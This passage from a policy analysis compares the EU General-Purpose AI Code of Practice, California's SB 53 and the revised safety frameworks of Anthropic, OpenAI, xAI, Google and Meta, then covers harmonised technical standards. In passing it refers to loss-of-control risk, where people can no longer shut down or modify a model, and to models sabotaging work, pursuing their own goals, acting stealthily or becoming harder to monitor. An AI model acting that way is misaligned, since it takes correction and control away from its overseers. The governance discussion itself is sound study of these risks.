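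Industry may have had more success with the Code's text. Prović and Soder say the experts reduced the whistleblower provisions in earlier drafts to a reference to existing EU law that probably would not protect employees in the United States. The final chapter mentions not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities, but only as one example of a healthy risk culture. Kodama and Chen call this a commitment, which seems too generous. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but considered the chapter the best framework of its kind. It is hard to tell how much was cut as a concession to companies and how much because the AI Act limits what a code can contain.

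The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared, seven have signed the safety chapter. Mistral had no published framework under the voluntary Seoul commitments, but as a signatory it has to write one for any model that poses systemic risk. The signatories meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that tries to keep their interpretations of the Code consistent.

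### What a signatory has to do

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the compute threshold. It then has four weeks to confirm its framework, which means getting the necessary approvals inside the company, and must do so at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the confirmation. The Office should therefore have about a week to read a new framework before the release, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply. Like the American state laws, the Code does not require an official to approve the framework.

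Much of what the framework must contain resembles the companies' voluntary documents, but some of it goes further. The developer has to name "trigger points", such as an amount of training compute, at which it will run quick tests while the model is still in development. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. It must also describe whether governments or other outsiders have any say in its decisions to proceed, and who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. One way to satisfy this last requirement is to have an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission study published in October, offers a detailed checklist for meeting it.

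With the framework in place, the developer identifies the risks of the particular model. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

A signatory must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. According to Papadatos, when the Code came out, no company's framework dealt fully with all four of the risks that the Code requires companies to address. Anthropic's did not cover manipulation, and Meta's did not cover loss of control. The Code's list is wider than California's because it includes cyberattacks by human hackers whom a model has made much more dangerous.

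For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". Papadatos considers this a major advance, because companies had mostly only compared test scores with capability thresholds. A test score measures what a model can do, but the probability of harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model, what else they would need, and how often the safeguards would fail. Nobody has good data on some of these factors, so a precise-looking estimate could easily be wrong, but the developer at least has to write down its assumptions.

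The developer then uses its own criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. For biological weapons, a developer might set a tier at the point where beginners using the model complete half the steps in a laboratory planning exercise. The developer must also allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that people get around. If it suspects that its testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, it might treat the tier as reached when beginners complete 40% of the steps. The Code does not set these percentages, so a competitor could set the tier at 80%.

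The developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. The developer makes this decision, and the AI Office learns about it from the next document.

That document is the model report, which the AI Office should receive by the day of release. It contains a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. In our example, the argument might no longer hold if someone published a reliable way around the classifier. The developer must include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, the known limitations of its safeguards, and a broad outline of how it plans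 to develop the model over the next six months. The samples let an official see whether the model failed at a task or misunderstood the question. The developer may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. The Office may therefore not see most of the evidence until people have been using the model for three weeks.

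The developer must update the model report when something undermines the report's argument, such as a serious incident, a new tool for the model or a better testing method. For its most capable models, it must do so at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must also review its framework at least once a year and record each time it did not follow the framework, with the reasons. Anthropic did something like this voluntarily in 2024. The Code does not require the developer to send the review to the AI Office, but the Office can ask for it. As with SB 53, the developer can amend its framework without permission, but it must keep the framework "state-of-the-art", log what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

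The public sees much less than the AI Office does. A developer has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it can leave out commercially sensitive details.

### What a company that does not sign must show

Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as its competitors, but because it did not sign the Code, it has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission says it expects such a company to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis". This analysis compares what the company does with what the Code requires.

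For a loss-of-control risk, the analysis would start with the Code's requirement of at least one measurable tier that the model has not reached. A company without such a tier would have to explain what it does instead, such as limiting what the model can do without human permission, and why this mitigates the risk equally well. It would then do the same for testing, security, incident reporting and the Code's other requirements. A good alternative should pass, since Article 55 does not require any particular method. But the company still has to read the whole Code and account for each difference, so refusing to sign saves it little work.

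According to the guidelines, non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. They may have to report changes to a model in more detail throughout its life. This extra work may be worthwhile for a company with a large legal department and an unusual approach to safety, but most others would probably find it easier to sign.

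### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, says the AI Office can now issue binding requests for information, evaluate models, require safeguards and accept binding commitments from companies. Companies have until 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

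The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Papadatos doubts that the fines will deter developers that already spend far more than they earn. The power to take a model off the European market is probably the more serious threat, since the company would lose all its European revenue from that model.

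The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but a breach of the Code is not in itself an offence. Suppose again that a developer switches off its weapons classifiers for a week. In California, the Attorney General would only need to show that the company had promised in its framework to run them. The Commission would need to show that without them the company was no longer adequately mitigating a systemic risk. The broken promise would be good evidence, because signatories commit to implement their frameworks, but the company could argue that its other safeguards were sufficient. However, the Commission could also pursue a company that had never promised to run classifiers, which California's framework duty does not allow.

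This makes European enforcement depend more on technical judgement, and the AI Office has few people to exercise it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. That is about one for each of the 33 models that Prović and Soder counted above the compute threshold a year earlier. The Digital Omnibus requires that the Office receive "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any particular sum.

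Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative before August. In the requests, the Office assumed that companies had already checked whether their models posed systemic risk, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. It asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. The recipients' names are not public.

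By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies have signed the Code, so they should already have been reporting serious incidents and revising their model reports after them. The Commission may have asked because the companies' reports were incomplete, or because it wanted information beyond them.

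The only publicly known enforcement so far consists of questions. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Four months is a short time for such an investigation, so the lack of a known penalty is not yet good evidence of weak enforcement.

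### The disinformation code as a precedent

The EU has used a code of practice before. In 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed a voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation, promising measures such as closing fake accounts and labelling political advertisements. When the Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it found that companies applied it unevenly and that there were no good indicators of its effects. A strengthened version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 more specific measures.

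Later that year, the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks, much as Article 55 does for AI models. In February 2025 the Commission recognised the disinformation code as a code of conduct under that law, with effect from 1 July. Platforms can use the code to help show that they are managing the risk of disinformation, and the law's yearly independent audits also cover their commitments under the code.

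Some companies left the code or reduced their commitments. Twitter withdrew in May 2023. In January 2025, a few weeks before the recognition, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos, and it dropped the code's fact-checking commitments. Other large platforms also shortened the list of measures they accepted. They could do this because signatories choose the measures that apply to their services. Political changes in the United States may explain part of the retreat, but the change in the code's legal status also gave companies a reason for it, because a commitment costs more when an auditor checks it every year.

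The first companies signed the disinformation code four years before the Digital Services Act existed, which contradicts Papadatos's argument that a presumption of conformity compelled companies to join. The signatories' later behaviour suggests that giving a code more legal weight can make companies more selective.

The AI Code is less exposed to this problem. A company can sign a single chapter, as xAI did, but it cannot sign the safety chapter and leave out the parts on manipulation or model reports. The underlying law also gives companies less reason to leave. Seven months after Twitter withdrew, the Commission opened proceedings against it, by then renamed X, under the Digital Services Act, partly over its handling of manipulated information. An AI developer that withdrew from the Code would still have to comply with Article 55 and would also have to produce something like a gap analysis.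 Signatories are more likely to seek weaker terms in the next version of the Code. Prović and Soder recommend updating it on a regular schedule, and each update will give signatories a chance to do this.

### Whether the Code demands too much or too little

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The text gives some support to the second objection, because the Code contains several requirements that Article 55 does not. It calls for forecasts of future models, a healthy risk culture and an executive who monitors risk independently of product development. It also forbids companies to take legal action against outside researchers who test their models responsibly or, in most cases, to delay publication of the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days.

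The Code's defenders can point to Article 56, which envisages codes that describe "measures, procedures and modalities" for managing systemic risks. A company could hardly show that it had assessed a risk without some procedure for doing so. Defenders can also reply that signing is voluntary, but the Commission weakens this reply by suggesting that non-signatories compare themselves with the Code, which makes it the benchmark for everyone. If the Commission fines a company, the company can still argue before the EU's Court of Justice that a measure has no basis in the Act. Kaplan's objection seems fairly strong for the provisions on company culture and organisation, and much weaker for those on testing, risk tiers and safeguards, which fit a natural reading of "assess and mitigate".

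Other critics think the Code leaves too much to developers. Papadatos, who broadly supports it, notes that companies still decide what level of risk is acceptable. Two developers with equally dangerous models could set very different risk tiers and both follow the Code's procedure. In American aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The open letter also warns that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify figures such as training compute and test results.

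There are gaps in coverage too. A developer can skip some of the work for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", and a model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the full process. Papadatos also notes that the AI Act does not cover models a company uses only internally. The Code covers a model's development as well as its release, but only if the model goes on the European market. SB 53 is stricter here because it requires developers to manage the risks of internal use.

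The Code limits this discretion more than the American laws do. It defines "appropriate", a word that many company frameworks leave open, as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so an official can ask whether a safeguard meets that standard. Many of its measures must also be at least "state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept. A company that kept an old classifier after researchers had shown how to build a much better one would have to justify that choice.

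The Code sets something close to a minimum standard for security. Every developer's security goal must at least cover attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. A company may use different security measures from those the Code lists if they achieve the same objectives. The drafters could write this requirement because security experts have long experience of what such a team can do. Nobody has comparable experience of how much a model must help a beginner before a biological attack becomes likely, and Papadatos accepts that regulators would currently find it hard to set thresholds for all risks.

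Model reports may eventually make this easier. The AI Office receives them, with almost no redactions, from every signatory with a systemic-risk model, so it can compare the tiers companies have chosen and ask the company with the loosest tier to justify it. It could do this now under Article 55, without waiting for a new code or a harmonised standard, if it has enough staff available.

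## How companies change their frameworks when the law refers to them

Once a law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, the company can leave the framework as it is, reword it, or write a separate document for the regulator. Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), and published it on 19 December 2025, about two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail how it would comply.

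### What the law reaches at Anthropic

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as an example of the practices the law would formalise. By December, it was using a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), to comply with the law, and was calling the RSP its voluntary policy, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. The FCF describes how Anthropic handles the risks of cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It also sorts models into tiers by capability and covers mitigations, the protection of model weights, and incident response.

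In the RSP, Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers for biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones, and in the FCF it describes tiers and mitigations for the same risk. If its engineers switched the classifiers off for a week, California's Attorney General would need to find a commitment in the FCF that this broke. The RSP's promise would probably not be enough, because Anthropic has named the FCF as its framework under the law.

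The Attorney General could argue that the RSP also counts as a framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the RSP fits that description fairly well. But Anthropic has added a footnote to explain that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance frameworks. This would make the argument harder to win.

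SB 53 is more likely to apply to the RSP through its ban on false statements. According to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, that ban is not limited to statements about the framework. If Anthropic wrote in a voluntary Risk Report that its classifiers were running when they were not, it could break the law. But a company that announces a plan and later changes its mind has not necessarily made a false statement, so the ban does little to make companies keep their promises.

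The legal document, the FCF, covers cyberattacks more fully than the voluntary RSP, which has no threshold for them. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic removed references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which remain in the FCF. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal in the policy. They suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

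### Version 3 of the RSP

In version 2.2 of its RSP, from May 2025, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that pledge.

This version was the first to separate Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The company's own plan includes the weapons classifiers. The earlier RSP had required Anthropic, at higher levels of capability, to have security strong enough to stop a well-resourced state from stealing model weights. That is now only an industry recommendation. Anthropic weakened its promises about more capable future models but did not lower any protection it already had in place.

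Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are "not hard commitments". In April 2026 it reported that it had achieved two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both are real steps, but launching the projects is much easier than making them work. Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

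In its new Risk Reports, Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If that comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

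Some commitments now depend on competitors directly. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
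- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these commits Anthropic to a delay when several companies are close together and one has poor safeguards, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and in version 3.1 it clarified that it remains free to pause.

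Some of the later revisions made the text more precise. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could not tell whether this referred to AI progress or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic now specifies that it means progress, and gives an example. If developers normally triple their computing power each year and also make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is

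$$3 \times 3 = 9$$

and doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of about

$$9^2 = 81$$

In version 3.4, Anthropic added that this test is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

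The threshold for new kinds of biological weapon now requires less damage but probably a more capable model. In February it covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May it has covered damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

The other revisions are also mixed. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction, but it guarantees the unredacted reports to only 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received them.

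| What Anthropic has written | Where | Can California fine it for a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers and mitigations for weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control | FCF | Yes |
| Keeping weapons classifiers at least as robust | RSP | Probably only if the FCF contains the same promise |
| Delaying models in some competitive situations | RSP | Probably only if the FCF contains the same promise |
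| Roadmap goals | Roadmap under the RSP | Probably not |
| Statements of fact in a Risk Report | Report under the RSP | Possibly, if materially false or misleading |

### The dispute over the pause

Anthropic presented version 3.0 as a way to keep what had worked and improve what had not. Its main argument for dropping the pledge was that the public faces the combined risk from every developer, so a pause by Anthropic helps only if it lowers that total. It also argued that if it fell behind less careful companies, it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

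Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP. Earlier versions also had an escape clause. The first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of the RSP's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

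Critics replied that this makes the original promise look worse. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with modestly stronger safeguards under the old policy, but asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

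Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to view it more favourably. They preferred that Anthropic drop the pledge and say why, rather than take either of two alternatives. It could have kept the pledge, actually paused and fallen behind, or kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its extra risk was small even when it was not. They also noted that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. However, they thought an actual pause would have been a more credible warning than a Risk Report can be, and that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was.

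The timing gives the critics some support, because Anthropic dropped a requirement at about the time it might have had to meet it. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for doing the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had mitigated the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic still published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6, so it was not avoiding the subject.

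The collective-action argument seems right that one company's pause can be useless or even harmful. But it is a weaker reason to drop the promise entirely, because a pause might also persuade governments or competitors to act. Williams and Freund argue that a company which believes only regulation can solve the problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In December 2025 it wanted a federal law with "flexible, lightweight requirements". By June 2026 it wanted governments to be able to stop a release (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In that proposal, it also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest recommendations.

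Anthropic could have dropped the pledge even if the RSP had been its legal document under SB 53. The law allows such changes as long as the company publishes and explains them, and Anthropic did both without being obliged to. Anthropic could have faced penalties only for breaking the pledge while it was in force.

### What the other companies did

OpenAI (2026) also split its framework in two on 28 May 2026. According to ControlPlane Labs' *They Asked for Regulation*, the Preparedness Framework had until then been OpenAI's document for SB 53, which is why the Midas Project could base its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is now its document for SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU.

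The Midas Project would find it harder to make the same complaint under the new framework. In it, OpenAI describes three tiers of cyber capability but does not tie a particular safeguard to any of them. It promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. The state would have to show that OpenAI had misjudged what was appropriate or acceptable, or had ignored its own judgement. The old framework may still support the complaint, because OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices and refers readers to the old one for details of how it decides on releases.

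The new document does cover more risks. Marchetti notes in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Manipulation is one of the four risks that the EU Code makes compulsory, and the new document includes it. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and lists no tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires measurable ones. The full version that goes to the AI Office may contain them.

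xAI has kept one document and rewritten it. In August 2025, xAI (2025) said its *Risk Management Framework* outlined "quantitative thresholds" that it might use to manage risk. On 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI issued the document under a new name with a statement that it complied with the California law. The June 2026 edition, xAI (2026), follows the structure of the EU Code and adds manipulation. In its sections on individual risks, xAI now promises to use and review benchmarks but gives no score that a model must reach or stay below.

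Two consecutive sentences in xAI's June text, on how it weighs the remaining risk, are identical to sentences OpenAI had published a month earlier. One of them mentions "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but xAI describes no such tiers in those sections. xAI may have copied OpenAI, or both may have used a common source, such as a template. METR (2025) published a template with example language drawn mainly from the Code, and cautioned that it did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

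Google also appears to use a single document. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of *The Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026, seven months after version 3.0. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI researcher, finds two main improvements. Google added lower thresholds that prompt action before a model could cause "severe" harm, and raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The researcher tentatively welcomes the single document and considers the split at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary.

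In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared version 1.1 of Meta's framework, from July 2025, with the Code. By July 2026, the Institute counted Meta among the companies with new or fuller frameworks, but did not say whether Meta had separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones.

### Which gaps remain

A December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, giving a baseline from before SB 53 took effect. Companies scored especially badly on stating how much risk they would tolerate, with none reaching 25%. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on committing to look for risks nobody had identified yet. For loss of control, they mostly described research plans instead of safeguards. Many also revised their frameworks without logging the changes and the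 reasons for them, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a revision made a framework stronger or weaker.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a separate assessment from that month, had similar results. It gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for their frameworks, xAI and Meta a D+, and DeepSeek and Alibaba failing grades.

Later versions have filled some of these gaps. xAI now describes a process for finding new kinds of risk. OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control. It warns that most of this part may change substantially, and promises to publish a log of material changes. Google has a new threshold for models that can recognise their situation and act stealthily.

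The companies have made much less progress on stating how much risk is too much. Google's new threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differs from the older one only in referring to "significant" instead of "severe" harm, and the GovAI researcher could not find an explanation for the difference. The stealth threshold applies when a serious loss of human control "cannot be ruled out", but it doesn't specify how to test for this. OpenAI and xAI rely on "acceptable" risk. Without new scores on Stelling and colleagues' criteria, the overall improvement is hard to measure.

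### Does legal force make promises vaguer?

The risk of a fine should push companies towards the vaguer wording discussed earlier. xAI's revisions fit this prediction, since it advertised numerical thresholds before SB 53 took effect and now gives none for individual risks. OpenAI's new framework also fits, since it came out less than four months after the Midas Project used the old one's wording against the company. But it also came out about two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and OpenAI says it wrote the document to explain how it meets its legal duties, so the timing is consistent with either that purpose or an attempt to reduce its legal risk.

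Companies also loosen promises without legal pressure, as Anthropic did in October 2024, before SB 53 or the EU Code existed. It dropped a rule about spending 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities and a fixed sixfold safety buffer between tests, replacing both with more general requirements. It said it did so because specific methods go out of date and the science could not yet support a precise buffer.

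The end of the pause pledge is also poor evidence for the prediction. ControlPlane Labs called the RSP revision a second test of SB 53, after GPT-5.3-Codex. But Anthropic had already moved its legal commitments into the FCF, so the framework duty probably no longer covered the RSP when Anthropic dropped the pledge from it. Fear of a fine under that duty is therefore very unlikely to have been the main reason for the change. Other legal worries may have played a part, but there is no evidence of this in the published texts.

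Google is the best counterexample, because it kept one framework, knew that the law referred to such documents, and still committed itself to stronger security. With so few companies and so many other things changing at once, the evidence supports only a modest conclusion. Documents written for regulators cover more risks and describe more procedures, but often leave the acceptable result vague. This may be partly because SB 53 and the Code mostly call for procedures.

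Keeping a voluntary framework separate from the one required by law could reduce the pressure on a company to be vague, because it can make ambitious promises in the voluntary one without risking a fine for missing them. The state cannot enforce those promises, though. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they use their voluntary frameworks to go beyond the law, and keeping a separate framework is useful only as long as they continue to do so.

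Anthropic made the opposite prediction about SB 53 in December 2025, writing that the law ensures companies cannot quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensifies. The texts partly support this. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks and nuclear weapons from the RSP without explanation but kept them in the FCF, and OpenAI brought manipulation back into its commitments through its legal document. If either company now wants to drop one of these risks from its California framework, it must publish the change and justify it.

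But California still lets the company drop the risk, and publication exposes only changes to the text. A company that stops following its framework without changing it may go unnoticed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

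## Technical standards written by private bodies and given legal effect

A company that writes its own safety framework decides how precise to make it. Technical standards are written by committees of engineers and other specialists, so no single company makes that decision. The committees try to set requirements that an outsider can check, such as how thick the steel of a boiler must be. Most of these committees belong to private organisations, and companies can ignore a standard until a law refers to it.

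### From a Commission request to a presumption of conformity

Since 1985 the EU has tried to limit its product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) governs the procedure, which starts when the European Commission sends a request to one or more of three recognised standards bodies. For the AI Act, it sent CEN and CENELEC a first request in 2023, before the Act had passed, and a revised one in 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas the standards should cover, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

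CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. Experts join through their national body. The committee drafts standards by consensus and invites public comments, and the national bodies vote on the text. Seven European Commission officials attend as observers. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that these officials explain the AI Act and point out problems but do not draft anything.

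The Commission then assesses the finished standard using a checklist. The criteria include whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. In February 2025 a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the draft AI standards and found problems with the level of detail and how the drafts fitted together.

If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The citation brings the presumption of conformity, which puts the burden of proof on the authorities. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

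### Where AI standards stand in late 2026

EN 18286 was the first standard to get through this procedure for the AI Act. It covers quality management systems, which are the procedures, records and responsibilities a company uses to control how it builds and maintains its products. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the standard's approval to June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October.

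EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which applies to providers of high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can follow the standard to get the presumption of conformity for its quality management. The presumption does not cover how accurately the software ranks applicants, because a different standard in the series addresses accuracy.

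No harmonised standard covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission limited its revised standardisation request to high-risk systems, so Anthropic cannot use EN 18286 to show that it has adequately assessed the risk of biological weapons under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. It could reuse some of the same record-keeping for its safety framework, but this would not give it a presumption of conformity.

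Developers may use the Code of Practice to show compliance with Article 55 only until a standard "is published", but it is unclear what counts as publication. EN 18286 took legal effect more than two months after CEN and CENELEC published it. If their publication counted, developers would lose the Code before they gained the presumption of conformity, so publication in the Official Journal is the more sensible reading. It is also unclear what would happen if a standard covered only cybersecurity. Developers would presumably still need the Code for testing and incident reporting, but Article 55 has no rule for this.

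The presumption could also protect a weak safeguard. If a developer's weapons classifier passed the test that a standard required, but the AI Office still thought the classifier was too weak, the Office would have to prove it, so a poor standard could be worse for the public than no standard.

### Incorporation by reference in the United States

American agencies give private standards legal force through incorporation by reference. An agency names one edition of a standard in a regulation, and companies must then follow that edition as if the agency had printed it in full. The Office of the Federal Register has to approve the incorporation, and the text must be "reasonably available" to the people it affects.

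The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless they find that doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget.

| | EU harmonised standard | US standard incorporated by reference |
|---|---|---|
| What gives it legal effect | The Commission cites it in the Official Journal | An agency names it in a regulation |
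| Must companies follow it? | No, but doing so brings a presumption of conformity | Usually yes |
| When does a new edition count? | When the Commission cites it | When the agency amends the regulation |

One of the oldest examples is the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 1905 a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. ASME published its first code ten years later, and states wrote it into their laws. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now requires reactor operators to follow parts of the modern version.

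The 1995 law has little to apply to in frontier AI, because Congress has not passed any of the bills before it and no federal agency has a general safety rule that could incorporate a standard. States can refer to standards in their own laws. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it uses them. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, also protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework. The Texas law names the "most recent version" of a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, so NIST can change what qualifies for protection by issuing a new edition.

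NIST has published several documents that a statute could cite:

- The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) describes how an organisation can govern, identify, measure and manage risks from AI.
- The *Generative AI Profile* (2024), which Texas uses, applies that framework to generative models and includes help with chemical and biological weapons among its risks.
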